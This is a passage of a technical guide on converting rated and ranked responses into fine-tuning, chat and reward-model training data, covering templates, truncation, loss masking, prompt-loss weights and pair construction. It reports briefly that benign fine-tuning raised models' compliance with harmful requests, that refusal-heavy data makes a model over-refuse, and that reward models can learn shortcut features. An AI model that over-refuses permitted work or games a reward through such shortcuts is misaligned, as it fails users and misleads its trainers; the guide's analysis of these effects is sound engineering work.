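The end token can also be present in the data and still have no effect. Training software processes several texts at once and fills up the shorter ones to the same length with a padding token. Some models have no padding token, and a common workaround is to use the end token instead. If the software then masks padding by its token number, it also masks the real end token, which is the one position where the model could have learned to stop. Giving the padding a separate number or masking by position solves the problem.

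Even when a model has learned to end its answers, the serving software must stop generation at the right token. Phi-3's template puts an end-of-turn marker after each message and an end-of-text token after the whole text. If the model produces the end-of-turn marker but the software stops only at the end-of-text token, generation continues past the end of the answer, even though the training data were correct.

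### Truncation

Every training run has a maximum sequence length, and the software usually cuts longer texts to fit. Suppose the limit is 128 tokens and the software cuts from the end. The bread prompt takes 12, leaving 116 for the answer. B and C fit. A loses its last four tokens and D its last 84, and both also lose their end token. The model then gets examples of stopping after short answers but none after long ones. Losing four tokens hardly changes A's content, but the missing end token may still affect how the model finishes long answers. Responses that reach a length limit during reinforcement learning raise a similar problem.

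A long prompt can leave no room for the answer. With a system message of 500 tokens and a limit of 512, the bread prompt fills the whole sequence. If the loss mask covers the prompt, a supervised example like this contributes nothing to training. If it doesn't, the model learns to write the system message. In a reward model's preference pair, A and C both disappear, which leaves two identical texts. Their score difference is always zero and the loss stays at log 2, about 0.69, so the model learns nothing from the pair, though it still counts as a training example in the project's statistics.

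Cutting tokens from the start keeps the answer but removes the system message and perhaps part of the question. In longer conversations, the cut may fall in the middle of a message. Removing whole messages avoids that, but Raschka warns that it can delete an old answer and keep the user's reply to it. The sequence is still valid, but the conversation no longer makes sense.

Dropping overlong examples is often safer than truncating them, but it removes long answers from the file. With a limit of 128 tokens, the bread record would lose A, one of its two best answers. A project that drops examples should count them and compare the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers that remain.

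### Where the prompt ends and the completion begins

Tokenising a prompt and its completion separately can give different tokens from tokenising them together. In many tokenisers, "Bread" with a leading space and "Bread" without one are different tokens. The first token the model learns to produce therefore depends on whether the converter puts the space at the end of the prompt or at the start of the completion.

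In Argilla's old training guide, the DPO prompts end in a space, but the code that later generates answers strips it. Suppose a prompt ends with "Response:" and a space, and the answer begins with "Bread". In training, the space is its own token, so the answer starts with the token for "Bread" without a leading space. In generation, the prompt ends at the colon, so the natural next token is "Bread" with a leading space. Training has therefore adjusted the probability of a different token from the one the model would naturally generate first. The effect is probably small, since models have usually seen many texts with irregular spacing, but it applies to every answer and is easy to avoid.

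Hugging Face's plain-text examples put the space between the prompt and completion at the start of the completion, as in "The sky is" followed by " blue." Tokenisers that attach spaces to the following word then produce the same tokens whether the software tokenises the two texts together or separately.

The boundary also matters for the loss mask. Some software tokenises the prompt alone, counts its tokens and masks that many at the start of the full text. If the end of the prompt merges with the beginning of the answer, the mask ends in the wrong place. Chat templates reduce this risk because ordinary text can't merge with a special marker, but they don't remove it completely. Phi-3's template, for example, has a line break after the assistant marker. If the answer also starts with a line break, a tokeniser that has a single token for two line breaks could merge them.

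Tokenising an answer a second time can cause a related fault in conversations with several turns. A model may have produced "stale" as two tokens, "st" and "ale". If the software saves the answer as text and tokenises it again for the next turn, it may get one token instead, so the training sequence differs from the one the model produced. Poolside avoids this by passing token IDs rather than text to and from the model during reinforcement learning (*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, 2026).

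### Tool calls, reasoning and Harmony

Many conversations now contain more than plain messages, such as tool calls. In Hugging Face's example, a user asks to have the living room lights turned on. The assistant's next message contains only a call to a function named `control_light`, with the room and desired state as arguments. The tool returns a message that the lights are on, and the assistant then writes "Done!" A separate dataset column lists the available functions and the arguments they accept, and the template usually adds this list to the system message.

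A converter that keeps only the role and text of each message would lose the tool call, because the message containing it has no text. If the converter also drops the tool's report, the remaining example teaches the model to answer "Done!" without calling the tool. Merging the report into the assistant's message teaches the model to write such reports itself, even when no lights have come on. Argilla's old chat format had no field for tool calls, so it could store them only as ordinary text. Raschka warns that writing tool calls as plain text, even valid JSON, instead of using the model's dedicated markers can make its tool use less accurate.

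OpenAI introduced a richer format, Harmony, with its open GPT OSS models. It adds a developer role for instructions from whoever builds the application and divides the assistant's output into channels. The next table shows where Harmony puts each kind of text and what may happen if a converter joins everything into one string.

| Content | Place in Harmony | Likely result in plain text |
|---|---|---|
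| Application's instructions | developer message | the instructions look like part of the user's question |
| Reasoning | analysis channel | the model shows its reasoning as part of the answer |
| Tool calls and notes | commentary channel | the model describes an action instead of taking it |
| Answer for the user | final channel | software can't tell where the answer begins |

The boundary between reasoning and answer also matters for feedback data because annotators may have read only the final answer. If so, and the converter joins the reasoning to the answer, the label also applies to text that nobody judged, and a reward model may learn to score features of the reasoning instead of the answer.

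Harmony's template also adds text that isn't in any of the messages. Hugging Face's example includes the model's knowledge cutoff date, the current date, a list of valid channels and a reasoning effort level, which the developer sets separately. Unless the converter fixes the current date, the same record can produce different prompts on different days. If a response came from a model set to low effort but the record doesn't include that setting, the template may insert a default level instead, and the model being trained then learns the wrong connection between the setting and the length of its reasoning.

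Poolside's template has a switch for reasoning. Just before the model starts, the template writes the marker that opens the reasoning section if the switch is on, or only the closing marker if it is off. Poolside left empty reasoning sections out of its supervised data, and its models learned to reason whenever the switch was on. Empty fields can also cause problems in a converter. *The Benchmark Gap*, by the model-hosting company Fireworks AI, reports that some users' programs passed an empty value for earlier reasoning, so the template wrote the word "none" into the prompt, which confused the model.

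New markers also need training before they are useful. Poolside initialised its markers with random values and left them unchanged until it began training on chats. This worked for the smaller Laguna model, but the larger one became unstable. Poolside then set each marker's values to the average of those for the ordinary tokens that spell it, and trained only the input and output layers for 100 steps before continuing. This produced the most stable training and the fewest badly formatted tool calls from the start.

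Bugs in the software that parses a model's output can look like problems in the training data. Poolside found that open-source tools for separating reasoning, answers and tool calls sometimes relied on text arriving one token at a time. When several tokens arrived together, the tools could silently drop whatever followed a marker. This looked exactly like the model misusing its markers, so the raw tokens are worth checking before changing the training data.

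### When the template differs between training and use

Poolside states that a missing line break or an extra space can significantly degrade a model deployed after reinforcement learning, but gives no figures. Such differences can arise because separate programs write out the conversation in training and in the finished product, and engineers may change either one. After every step in which the model generates text, Poolside therefore uses the production template to write out the conversation so far and checks that it matches the training text character for character. The model's own output is inserted unchanged, so the check tests the markers and spacing around that output but could miss a fault in how the finished product reads and stores it.

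In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a mismatch. They fine-tuned three small chat models on Dolly, the instruction collection that Argilla's guide also used, once with each model's own chat template and once without its markers. They tested every model with the chat template, as in normal use. The quality scores below are ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer. The harm scores are the percentage of harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench test that the model complied with.

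| Model | Quality: untrained | Without template | With template | Harm: untrained | Without template | With template |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.84 | 24.27 | 29.10 | 26.72 | 27.12 | 28.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22.35 | 23.66 | 30.05 | 16.04 | 28.71 | 53.18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.46 | 23.93 | 29.15 | 36.29 | 35.15 | 41.67 |

"Untrained" here means before this extra training, since all three were already chat models. Training without the template, and so in a different format from the one in use, gave Llama 48% of the improvement it got from training in the matching format. The figure was 22% for Qwen and 17% for Gemma. Part of the difference may be style, because ROUGE-L favours answers worded like those in the reference data.

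The harm scores complicate the advice to match templates. Although Dolly contains ordinary requests, training on it with the chat template made all three models, especially Gemma, more willing to answer harmful ones. On a second safety test, HarmBench, all three also complied with more harmful requests than before training. Llama and Qwen complied less often when trained without the template than with it, but Gemma complied more often, at 20.37% without it against 13.25% with it. A plausible explanation for most of these results is that training without the template changes a model's behaviour in chats less, so it brings fewer improvements and does less damage to refusals.

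Budathoki and colleagues doubt that weaker instruction-following explains the better safety scores. Their main experiments used distillation, in which a small model also learns to match a larger model's probabilities for each token. They point out that Llama distilled without the template had lower quality than Llama fine-tuned with it, yet complied with more harmful requests on HarmBench. That comparison changes the training method as well as the template, so it doesn't settle the question. A developer who matches the template should still retest refusals after training on harmless data.

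Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, saw more serious damage from leaving out the chat template. They taught chat models invented facts from plain sentences and found that training without it "strongly degraded" the models' ability to follow instructions, though they give no measurements. They solved the problem by presenting every sentence as a user's message. Their training texts were isolated facts instead of questions with answers, and they updated all the models' weights, while Budathoki and colleagues trained a small set of added weights. Either difference might explain the greater damage.

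Studies from before chat templates were standard found a similar dependence on the training format. *ALERT* (2022) tested OPT, a family of open models, with five templates for reasoning tasks. Fine-tuning made the models favour a particular template and less able to adapt to others. Some of the apparent loss came from exact-match scoring, since the fine-tuned models did better than the originals once the researchers separated the content of answers from their format. *CrisisSense-LLM* (2024) trained models to classify social media posts about disasters, and their accuracy fell significantly when the prompt differed from the one used in training. The prompts differed in the wording and structure of the whole instruction, which is a much larger change than a missing line break.

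### Training on several wordings

Training on varied prompts can make a model less dependent on a single format. In a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) used 48 training datasets, each with 4 to 15 wordings of the instruction, and tested four models on 11 datasets not used in training. Mixing all the wordings at random raised ROUGE-L by 1.4 to 4.1 points over the average for models trained on a single wording.

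Some of that gain may come from extra training, because each additional wording added training steps. Sadrieh reports that longer training brought no gain in initial tests, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The choice of a single wording also mattered. For Qwen3-8B, one of the larger models, two wordings gave results 8.4 points apart, several times the gain from mixing. No wording was best for every model, so a project can't rely on another project's choice.

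Of the three arrangements that used several wordings of each question, putting every wording of a question into the same training batch gave the worst results. Sadrieh suggests that the wordings interfere with each other. For 57% of the parameters in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions, and averaging the updates cancelled about a fifth of their size. Random mixing makes a batch unlikely to contain several wordings of the same question.

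More wordings generally made the two smaller models more robust, but each addition tended to help less than the last. The models were still sensitive to phrasing, with a gap between the best and worst wording of 34% to 57% of the average score, depending on the model.

These results concern the wording of the user's message and don't suggest varying the role markers. Users phrase questions in many ways, so varied wording makes the training data resemble real use. The application's software adds the markers and can use the same ones every time. For the bread record, a converter could add "What makes bread stale?" as a second version of the question and leave everything around it unchanged.

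### Changing the template only at inference

Many experiments change only the prompt format when testing a finished model. They measure how sensitive the model is to format, but not what it would have learned from differently formatted data. Sadrieh cites work by Sclar and colleagues that found accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points between formats that had the same meaning and varied only in details such as separators, capital letters and spacing.

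A model's own chat template doesn't always give the best score in such tests. *CaLLM* (2026) compared the native template of Google's Gemma 3 with Alpaca's instruction template, which uses ordinary headings. On one set of tasks, the native template scored 0.21 and Alpaca's scored 0.31, with the largest differences on tasks that required structured output. On another set, the two were about equal overall, but the native template did better on classification and worse on longer answers. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 mathematics questions each, with one worked example in the prompt. All six were less accurate with their chat template than without it.

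These benchmarks often expect a short answer in a particular form, and a model in chat mode may write a longer reply that the scoring program handles badly. The results could therefore reflect the form of the answers as much as their quality. They are a reason to test a model in more than one format, but they don't show that leaving the markers out of its training data would have been better. Budathoki and colleagues did change the training data, and all three models they tested gave better answers in chats when trained with the chat template.

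## Examples for supervised fine-tuning and chat completion

After the chat template turns a prompt and its answer into tokens, a converter for supervised fine-tuning must still mark which tokens count in the loss. It must also select which answers the model should imitate, and ratings are a less clear guide to this than they seem.

### The masked loss

Let the mask mₜ be 1 for a token that counts and 0 for one that is only context. The loss on a sequence of tokens x is

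L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / Σₜ mₜ,

which is the average of −log p over the tokens whose mask is 1. If the model gives three answer tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the loss is 0.92. Two prompt tokens with a probability of 0.01 each would raise it to 2.40 if they counted, although the model predicts the answer no worse.

Sebastian Raschka points out that the masked prompt still serves as context, so training also changes how the model processes prompts, and masking saves neither computation nor memory. For A, the mask is 0 on the 12 prompt tokens, which include the assistant marker, and 1 on the 120 answer tokens and the marker that ends them. Each token is the target for the position before it, so many training programs shift the labels by one position. If the converter has already shifted them, the model learns to predict the wrong tokens.

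### Choosing the answers to imitate

The three good candidates in the bread record are A, B and the rewrite C2. A file built from them leaves out C, D and all twelve ratings, so it contains no judgement that one answer was worse than another. An example made from A looks the same whether annotators preferred A to three other answers or never saw any others.

A project can use only demonstrations. This is the most literal use of the method, but it is expensive and ignores the ratings. Only C2 among the bread answers might qualify, if the project counts a rewrite as a demonstration.

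Choosing the best-rated response to each prompt requires no extra work, but it produces a training target even when all the responses are bad. If four answers to another question scored 2, 1, 1 and 1, the answer that scored 2 would become an example to imitate. A minimum score avoids this by dropping the prompt, but the dropped prompts are probably the hardest for the model. The exact threshold can also matter a lot. In the bread record, requiring a mean of at least 4 keeps answers A and B, while requiring at least 3 also keeps D, on which the annotators disagreed completely. D's 200 tokens would then make up 56% of the answer text.

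OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* favours a smaller amount of good data over a larger amount of poor data. It also warns that if 60% of the training answers are refusals but only 5% should be, the model will refuse too often. A rating threshold could cause this imbalance if annotators give polite refusals a 4 and rate imperfect attempts lower. Manning's *Instruction Fine-tuning*, a publisher's summary of a textbook chapter, puts the useful amount at around a million prompts for models that will go on to reinforcement learning, and notes that later stages can correct some of the noise. A project that stops after supervised fine-tuning has no later stage to correct noise, so it should set a stricter threshold.

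### Putting the rating into the prompt

Low-rated answers can stay in the file if the prompt includes their ratings. The model then learns what answers of each quality look like, and the application always puts the highest rating in its prompts. In the bread record, the converter could round the mean ratings and write "Quality: 4" before the question for A and B, "Quality: 3" for D and "Quality: 2" for C. This uses 420 answer tokens, compared with 160 for A and B alone.

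Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed this idea at NVIDIA in *SteerLM*, an alternative to reinforcement learning. They first train a model on human ratings to predict attributes of a response, such as quality, humour and helpfulness. This model labels other datasets, and would give C2 the rating it lacks. They then fine-tune the main model with the labels in the prompt. They can also sample new answers from the tuned model and fine-tune it again. *HelpSteer* (2023) used a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters to predict nine attributes, and a main model with 70 billion parameters.

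NVIDIA reported that a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model scored 655.75 on the Vicuna benchmark, compared with 646.25 for Guanaco 65B and 612.75 for a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained by reinforcement learning. The models differ in size and origin, so these scores are weak evidence that the format improves results.

The loss also does not measure whether a generated answer has the requested quality. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in the HelpSteer2 paper. Their SteerLM 2.0 samples several answers from the original SteerLM model and trains the new one towards those that best match the requested attributes. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a version of SteerLM drifted far from the supervised model, while DPO stayed much closer. The SteerLM version also reached a very large perplexity, meaning that its text had become very improbable. The original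 SteerLM trained on answers from existing datasets instead of sampling them from the supervised model, so the reimplementation may have caused the failure. Researchers still use the format for comparison. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes a SteerLM-style baseline trained on 361,018 conversations with a list of attributes and levels before each question.

*Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) puts the better and the worse answer into the same sequence, whereas a rating in the prompt describes one answer at a time. For the bread record, the sequence would contain the question, "Bad", answer C, "Good" and answer A, in that order. The model can then use C as context while it learns to write A. When the trained model is used, the prompt ends with "Good".

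Liu and colleagues excluded the feedback words from the loss. Their paper is less clear about whether the bad answer counts, since in one passage the loss covers all the remaining tokens and in another it is averaged over the last answer only. The two answers in a pair are often similar, so the model could lower its loss by copying the first. To discourage this, they randomly hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens.

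The Chain of Hindsight paper trained GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and OPT models on three preference datasets. Evaluators compared Chain of Hindsight with each alternative. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each side won, and the rest were ties.

| Alternative | Summaries: alternative | Summaries: Chain of Hindsight | Dialogue: alternative | Dialogue: Chain of Hindsight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
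| Pretrained model | 19.9 | 57.5 | 15.2 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 28.2 | 44.0 | 19.1 | 39.4 |
| Fine-tuning with ratings in the prompt | 29.6 | 42.3 | 22.1 | 36.8 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on bad answers | 21.4 | 61.7 | 13.9 | 56.0 |
| PPO | 30.8 | 45.3 | 23.4 | 36.9 |

Chain of Hindsight beat every other method, except on smaller models, where it did slightly worse than the supervised baselines. Fine-tuning with a rating in the prompt came about as close to Chain of Hindsight as PPO did, and it is much simpler than PPO. Directly lowering the probability of bad answers worked badly. The wording of the feedback mattered little, since evaluators called it a tie in 74.3% of comparisons between fuller phrases and bare good-or-bad labels. These results date from 2023, the models are now old, and the researchers who proposed Chain of Hindsight also tuned the PPO baseline.

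### Fine-tuning on chosen answers

Deleting the rejected answers from a preference dataset takes one line of code and leaves examples for supervised fine-tuning. However, a chosen answer is only better than the rejected one, and may still be bad. This problem is worst in safety data. If two answers to a request for help with a burglary both contain advice, the annotator picks the less harmful one, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to give it.

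Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset contains many pairs of this kind. On the dataset's card, Anthropic warns that supervised training of dialogue agents on the data is likely to produce harmful models, and says the data are meant for training preference models.

Liu and colleagues used this dataset for their dialogue tests, and their table indirectly compares fine-tuning on preferred answers with PPO by measuring both against Chain of Hindsight. In dialogue, fine-tuning trailed Chain of Hindsight by 20.3 percentage points and PPO trailed it by 13.5. For summaries, the margins were 15.8 and 14.5. Fine-tuning on preferred answers did improve on the pretrained model in both tasks, but that is a low bar. In a separate comparison, models fine-tuned on the preferred answers from open datasets performed considerably worse than Koala, a model fine-tuned on conversations that users had with ChatGPT.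 Annotators can only choose among the answers they are shown, and most of those came from weaker models.

OpenAI nevertheless recommends supervised fine-tuning on some or all of the preferred responses before DPO, if the data are high quality. This is compatible with Anthropic's warning if the developer has good reason to think the preferred responses are good in themselves. Absolute ratings, such as the rating of response A in the bread record, provide such a reason.

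### Chat-completion files

A chat-completion file stores each conversation, usually on its own line, as a list of messages that each have a role and content. In the bread example, the user message contains the question and the assistant message contains A. For longer conversations, the conversion must specify which assistant messages are training targets.

Assistant messages in OpenAI's format can have a weight of 0 or 1. In one example, a sarcastic chatbot answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris", the user asks for more sarcasm, and the chatbot gives a sarcastic answer. The first answer has weight 0, so it serves as context, and the model learns only the second. The same weighting would work for a conversation in which the assistant gives C, the user objects, and the assistant then gives A. Without a weight of 0 on C, the model would learn to give the poor answer first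 and correct it when the user complains.

Sources differ on which assistant messages are used for training by default. The forum post *How to assign weights during chat based fine tuning?* quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that training covers all assistant messages unless a weight excludes them. OpenAI's *How to fine-tune chat models* instead describes the final message as the completion and everything before it as the prompt. Setting every weight explicitly avoids this ambiguity.

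Some projects split long conversations into several examples, each ending with a different assistant reply. If a conversation with three replies becomes three examples and the mask keeps only the last reply in each, the model trains on every reply once. If the mask keeps all assistant replies, the model trains on the first reply three times and the last one once. In conversations with tools, the mask must also separate tool calls from their results, since the model should learn to write the calls but not the results, which come from outside. Raschka advises taking the positions of these passages from the template software, because a search for the word "assistant" will also find it inside messages.

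Argilla's old chat format used one row per message. In its customer-service example, a function creates a random chat identifier, then writes the system message as turn 0, the user's question with its background text as turn 1 and the response as turn 2. The turn numbers are text, so sorting them alphabetically puts turn 10 before turn 2. The function also takes the first response in the record as the target without looking at any others. The rows have no field for weights, so the converter has to add them when it groups the rows into message lists.

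### OpenAI's fine-tuning service

Argilla produced these rows for OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which OpenAI is now winding down. According to OpenAI's timeline, organisations that had never run fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026. From July 2, organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could no longer start training jobs. The remaining customers can create training jobs until January 6, 2027.

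Fine-tuned models work only as long as the models they are based on. GPT-4.1 nano is scheduled to shut down on October 23, 2026, and GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on January 14, 2027. A model fine-tuned on the last permitted day would run for about a week. New projects have little reason to build a converter for this service, but message lists remain useful because TRL and other open-source tools accept them.

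### Loss on the prompt

Training programs usually mask the prompt, but they can instead count errors on prompt tokens at a fraction of their full weight. OpenAI's fine-tuning service had a setting for this until January 2024, with a default of 0.01. OpenAI described it as a way to stabilise training when completions are short. Argilla's trainer set the weight to 0.1.

The effect of masking the prompt depends on the relative lengths of the prompt and answer. In Raschka's example of a 1,000-token prompt with a 50-token answer, about 95% of the terms in an unmasked loss would come from the prompt. In the bread record, the prompt would account for 9% of the counted tokens with A and 23% with B.

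*Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024) tested ten prompt weights from 0 to 1 on the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2, using three versions of the Alpaca instruction data and 13 benchmarks. In two versions of the data, completions were on average about three and eight times as long as prompts, and the prompt weight had no significant effect. In the third, completions were less than a tenth as long as prompts, and the fitted optimum was 0.24. On that short-completion data, choosing the weight well raised scores by about 20 percentage points on benchmarks with long answers, where weights near 1 did best. The gain was below two points on multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks.

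Small prompt weights made the training loss less stable, so stability doesn't explain the gains. Huerta-Enochian and Ko suggest instead that higher weights reduce memorisation and that small weights keep the model closer to its pretrained state. Another possible explanation is that they made most of their short-completion data by inverting the task, so the prompt contains an answer and the model has to write the original question. For the bread record, the prompt would contain A and the completion would be "Why does bread go stale?" Putting loss on such prompts trains the model on the original long answers, which would help it write long answers. The 20-point gain may therefore not apply to ordinary records with long user messages. They also ran each setting only once.

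Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, varied the weight on the response as well. Each weight could be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, which gives 35 settings, excluding the one where both are zero. They trained five models on each of three datasets at every setting, for a total of 525 trained models. The datasets were LIMA (about 1,000 examples), Alpaca-Cleaned (52,000) and 150,000 examples from Tülu 2. The table compares the usual loss with the best setting, averaged over five benchmarks.

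| Model | Tülu 2: usual | Tülu 2: best | Alpaca: usual | Alpaca: best | LIMA: usual | LIMA: best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.60 | 31.61 | 28.29 | 32.48 | 24.57 | 24.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 47.19 | 48.42 | 48.85 | 50.87 | 38.15 | 38.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.68 | 44.94 | 42.08 | 42.34 | 40.44 | 41.07 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.69 | 64.69 | 53.24 | 64.02 | 52.31 | 52.99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.11 | 62.70 | 52.54 | 59.81 | 45.48 | 50.54 |

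Chatterjee and colleagues report an average relative gain of 6.55% and conclude that the usual loss is never the best choice. (The paper prints one gain, for Gemma on Alpaca-Cleaned, as 1.04%, but the scores give about 4.1%.) The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because they picked the best of 35 settings using the same benchmarks they report. If all 35 were equally good and differed only by chance, there would still be about a 65% chance that the usual loss came first in none of the 15 cases. Eight of the 15 gains are below 3%, though the gains of 11% to 16% for Llama-3-8B are harder to dismiss.

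Their case for prompt loss has a similar weakness. On individual benchmarks, a non-zero prompt weight was best in 43 of 75 cases, or 57%. But 30 of the 35 settings have a non-zero prompt weight, so chance would produce about 86%. Fully masking the prompt (zero weight) was best three times as often as chance would predict. Part of the reported gain also has little to do with prompts. When the prompt weight is zero, lowering the response weight multiplies the whole loss by a constant, which resembles a change in the learning rate. Mistral's best setting on Tülu 2 had zero prompt weight and a reduced response weight.

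In a better test, the settings selected after supervised fine-tuning still performed better after DPO, by 2.44% on average, though on the same benchmarks.

The two studies also disagree about when prompt loss helps. Huerta-Enochian and Ko found an effect with short completions, while Chatterjee and colleagues found that the best prompt weight rose with the relative length of completions. The second finding is weak evidence because it comes from a correlation across only three datasets.

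Masking the prompt is therefore a sensible default, especially when prompts are long or repeat instructions that the application will supply anyway. Computing loss on the prompt makes sense when the model should also be able to write that text, for instance to simulate both sides of a conversation. It may also be worth testing on a small dataset with very short answers, by comparing results with and without masking on held-out questions.

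### Packing and token averaging

Including their prompts and end markers, A is 133 tokens long and B is 53. Processing them side by side requires adding 80 padding tokens to B. Packing avoids this padding by joining several examples into one sequence, which would be 186 tokens long for A and B.

The software should then stop tokens in one example from attending to the others. Otherwise the model learns to write B with the bread question and A in its context, and might learn to give a shorter answer whenever a question is repeated. The risk is higher for records with several good responses to one prompt, since their examples often sit next to each other in the file. The loss masks have to follow the same boundaries as the examples. Some packing programs also cut the joined text at a fixed length, which can leave the second half of an answer in a sequence without its question.

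With or without packing, the weight of each example depends on how the loss is averaged. If it is averaged over tokens, A's 120 tokens carry 75% of the weight and B's 40 carry 25%. Averaging within each answer first gives A and B equal weight, which seems fairer to short answers but also changes which answer the model learns to prefer. Suppose A and B answer the same prompt and start with different words. Under token averaging, both first words have the same weight, so the loss is lowest when the model picks each one half the time. Under answer averaging, each token of B weighs three times as much as a token of A, so the loss is lowest when the model picks B's first word three times out of four. Real training runs rarely reach this minimum, and most prompts have only one answer, but the calculation suggests that answer averaging favours short answers.

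The way a program batches examples can also switch between these rules by accident. If A and B are in separate batches and the program averages the loss within each batch before combining the results, B's tokens again get triple weight, whereas putting both in one batch gives every token the same weight. Summing the loss over all the batches in an update and dividing once by the total number of counted tokens gives the same result however the examples are grouped.

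## Comparisons for training a reward model

Reward modelling can also use C and D, which supervised fine-tuning usually discards. The converter has to turn the ratings or rankings into pairs of texts that differ only in the answer.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

With x for the prompt, y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the usual loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Here r is the model's score, and σ turns a score difference into a Bradley-Terry probability, as in the loss for soft labels. The loss is 0.69 if A and C have equal scores, 0.13 if A is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 if A is 2 points behind. The size of the gradient on each score equals the probability that the model assigns to the wrong outcome, which is 0.12 when A is 2 points ahead and 0.88 when it is 2 points behind. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model gets wrong.

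Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the layer of a language model that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. In the standard design, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows in code, the new layer computes the score from the model's internal state at the last non-padding token, normally the end-of-sequence token. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the state at that point reflects the whole answer. Each sequence gets one score, whatever its length, and the other tokens have no targets, so the converter doesn't need a loss mask.

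The end token therefore matters here too. If the training texts lack it but later texts include it, the model has to score from a token it wasn't trained to score from. If the end token also serves as padding, software that identifies padding by token ID mistakes the end token for padding and takes the score one token too early, at the last word or punctuation mark of the answer.

In TRL, the trainer drops a pair if either text exceeds the maximum length, 1,024 tokens by default. This avoids the pairs of identical texts that truncation can produce, but it can also discard an answer that would fit on its own. With a limit of 128 tokens, only B against C would remain from the bread record.

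### Why both texts need the same prompt

Any score can be written as r(x, y) = a(x) + b(x, y), where a(x) depends only on the prompt and b(x, y) depends on how the response fits it. When both texts share a prompt, the score difference is

b(x, y⁺) − b(x, y⁻),

because a(x) cancels. When the chosen text has the prompt x₁ and the rejected text has x₂, the difference is

[a(x₁) − a(x₂)] + [b(x₁, y⁺) − b(x₂, y⁻)].

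The model can now lower its loss by learning which prompts go with chosen answers, without learning anything about the answers. This doesn't help the reward model later when it compares several responses to one prompt, because a(x) depends only on the prompt and adds the same amount to every score.

Because a(x) cancels, however, the loss can't determine it. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to the bread question would leave the loss of every bread pair unchanged. Scores for answers to different questions are therefore not comparable. Wang and colleagues give an example in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their best reward model gave scores between −33.5 and 2.65 on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 choices between a better and a worse response. A response with a score of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one.

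Developers can at least fix the overall level of the scores. For InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, OpenAI shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). TRL has an optional extra loss term, (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², with a recommended weight of 0.01. This term pulls the average score of each pair towards zero whether both answers are excellent or both are useless, so a score of 1 still doesn't mean the same thing for every prompt.

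In April 2025, Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the guide to TRL's reward trainer, required the implicit format, in which the chosen and rejected texts each contain their own copy of the prompt. By August 2026, the trainer also accepted a separate prompt column, which it joined to both completions before tokenising them. A converter that writes the implicit format has to check that the two copies of the prompt match, which a separate column makes unnecessary.

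The newer guide's sample conversion produces two copies but builds both from the same variable. It uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The code removes ties first, which is necessary because the next step counts every row that model A didn't win as a win for model B. It also keeps only the first message and the first reply. If a conversation had several turns, its vote may have depended on a later answer that the code dropped.

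### Mismatched prompts in Argilla's example

The reward-modelling example in Argilla's old training guide breaks the shared-prompt rule. It uses the curated Dolly data, in which annotators could edit a record's instruction and background text as well as its response. The conversion function puts the edited versions of all three into the chosen text and the originals into the rejected text, so the two prompts can differ.

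| Part | Chosen text | Rejected text |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Answer based on the text: Is Leucascidae a sponge" | "Is Leucascidae a sponge" |
| Context | one sentence about Leucascidae | the same sentence, then a footnote marker (a 1 in square brackets) |
| Response | "Yes" | the context sentence repeated, without the marker |

Only the last row concerns the response. The footnote marker is a shortcut, a feature that separates chosen from rejected text although it isn't what the annotators judged. According to the guide, the original Dolly data contained many such markers, left over from reference lists, and they caused models to invent references. Removing them was sensible for supervised fine-tuning, but in these pairs it means that a marker in the context often identifies the rejected text.

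Some pairs may differ only in the prompt. In the guide's example about the airline Virgin Australia, the annotator kept the response word for word, but the context lost its footnote markers. The function compares the whole chosen and rejected texts, so it still produces a pair with the same response on both sides, and the model can only learn to prefer one version of the prompt.

This criticism is based on reading the published code, not on a measured failure. The guide tests the trained model on only one question, whether a toad is a frog. The answer "Yes" scored 5.48, and a sentence copied from the context scored 2.29. Both answers had the same prompt, so the test couldn't reveal a bias towards certain prompts. "Yes" also beat a copied sentence in the sponge pair, so the correct order here is weak evidence that the model would rank answers to other questions correctly.

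To fix this, the converter should use one version of the prompt for both texts and compare only the responses when looking for duplicates. Argilla's DPO example, in the same guide, does this with the original instruction and context. However, an annotator who changed the question was answering the new version, so the answer may not fit the original. "Yes" answers both versions of the sponge question, but when an edit changes what the user is asking, neither prompt gives a fair comparison and the converter should drop the record.

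### From rankings to pairs

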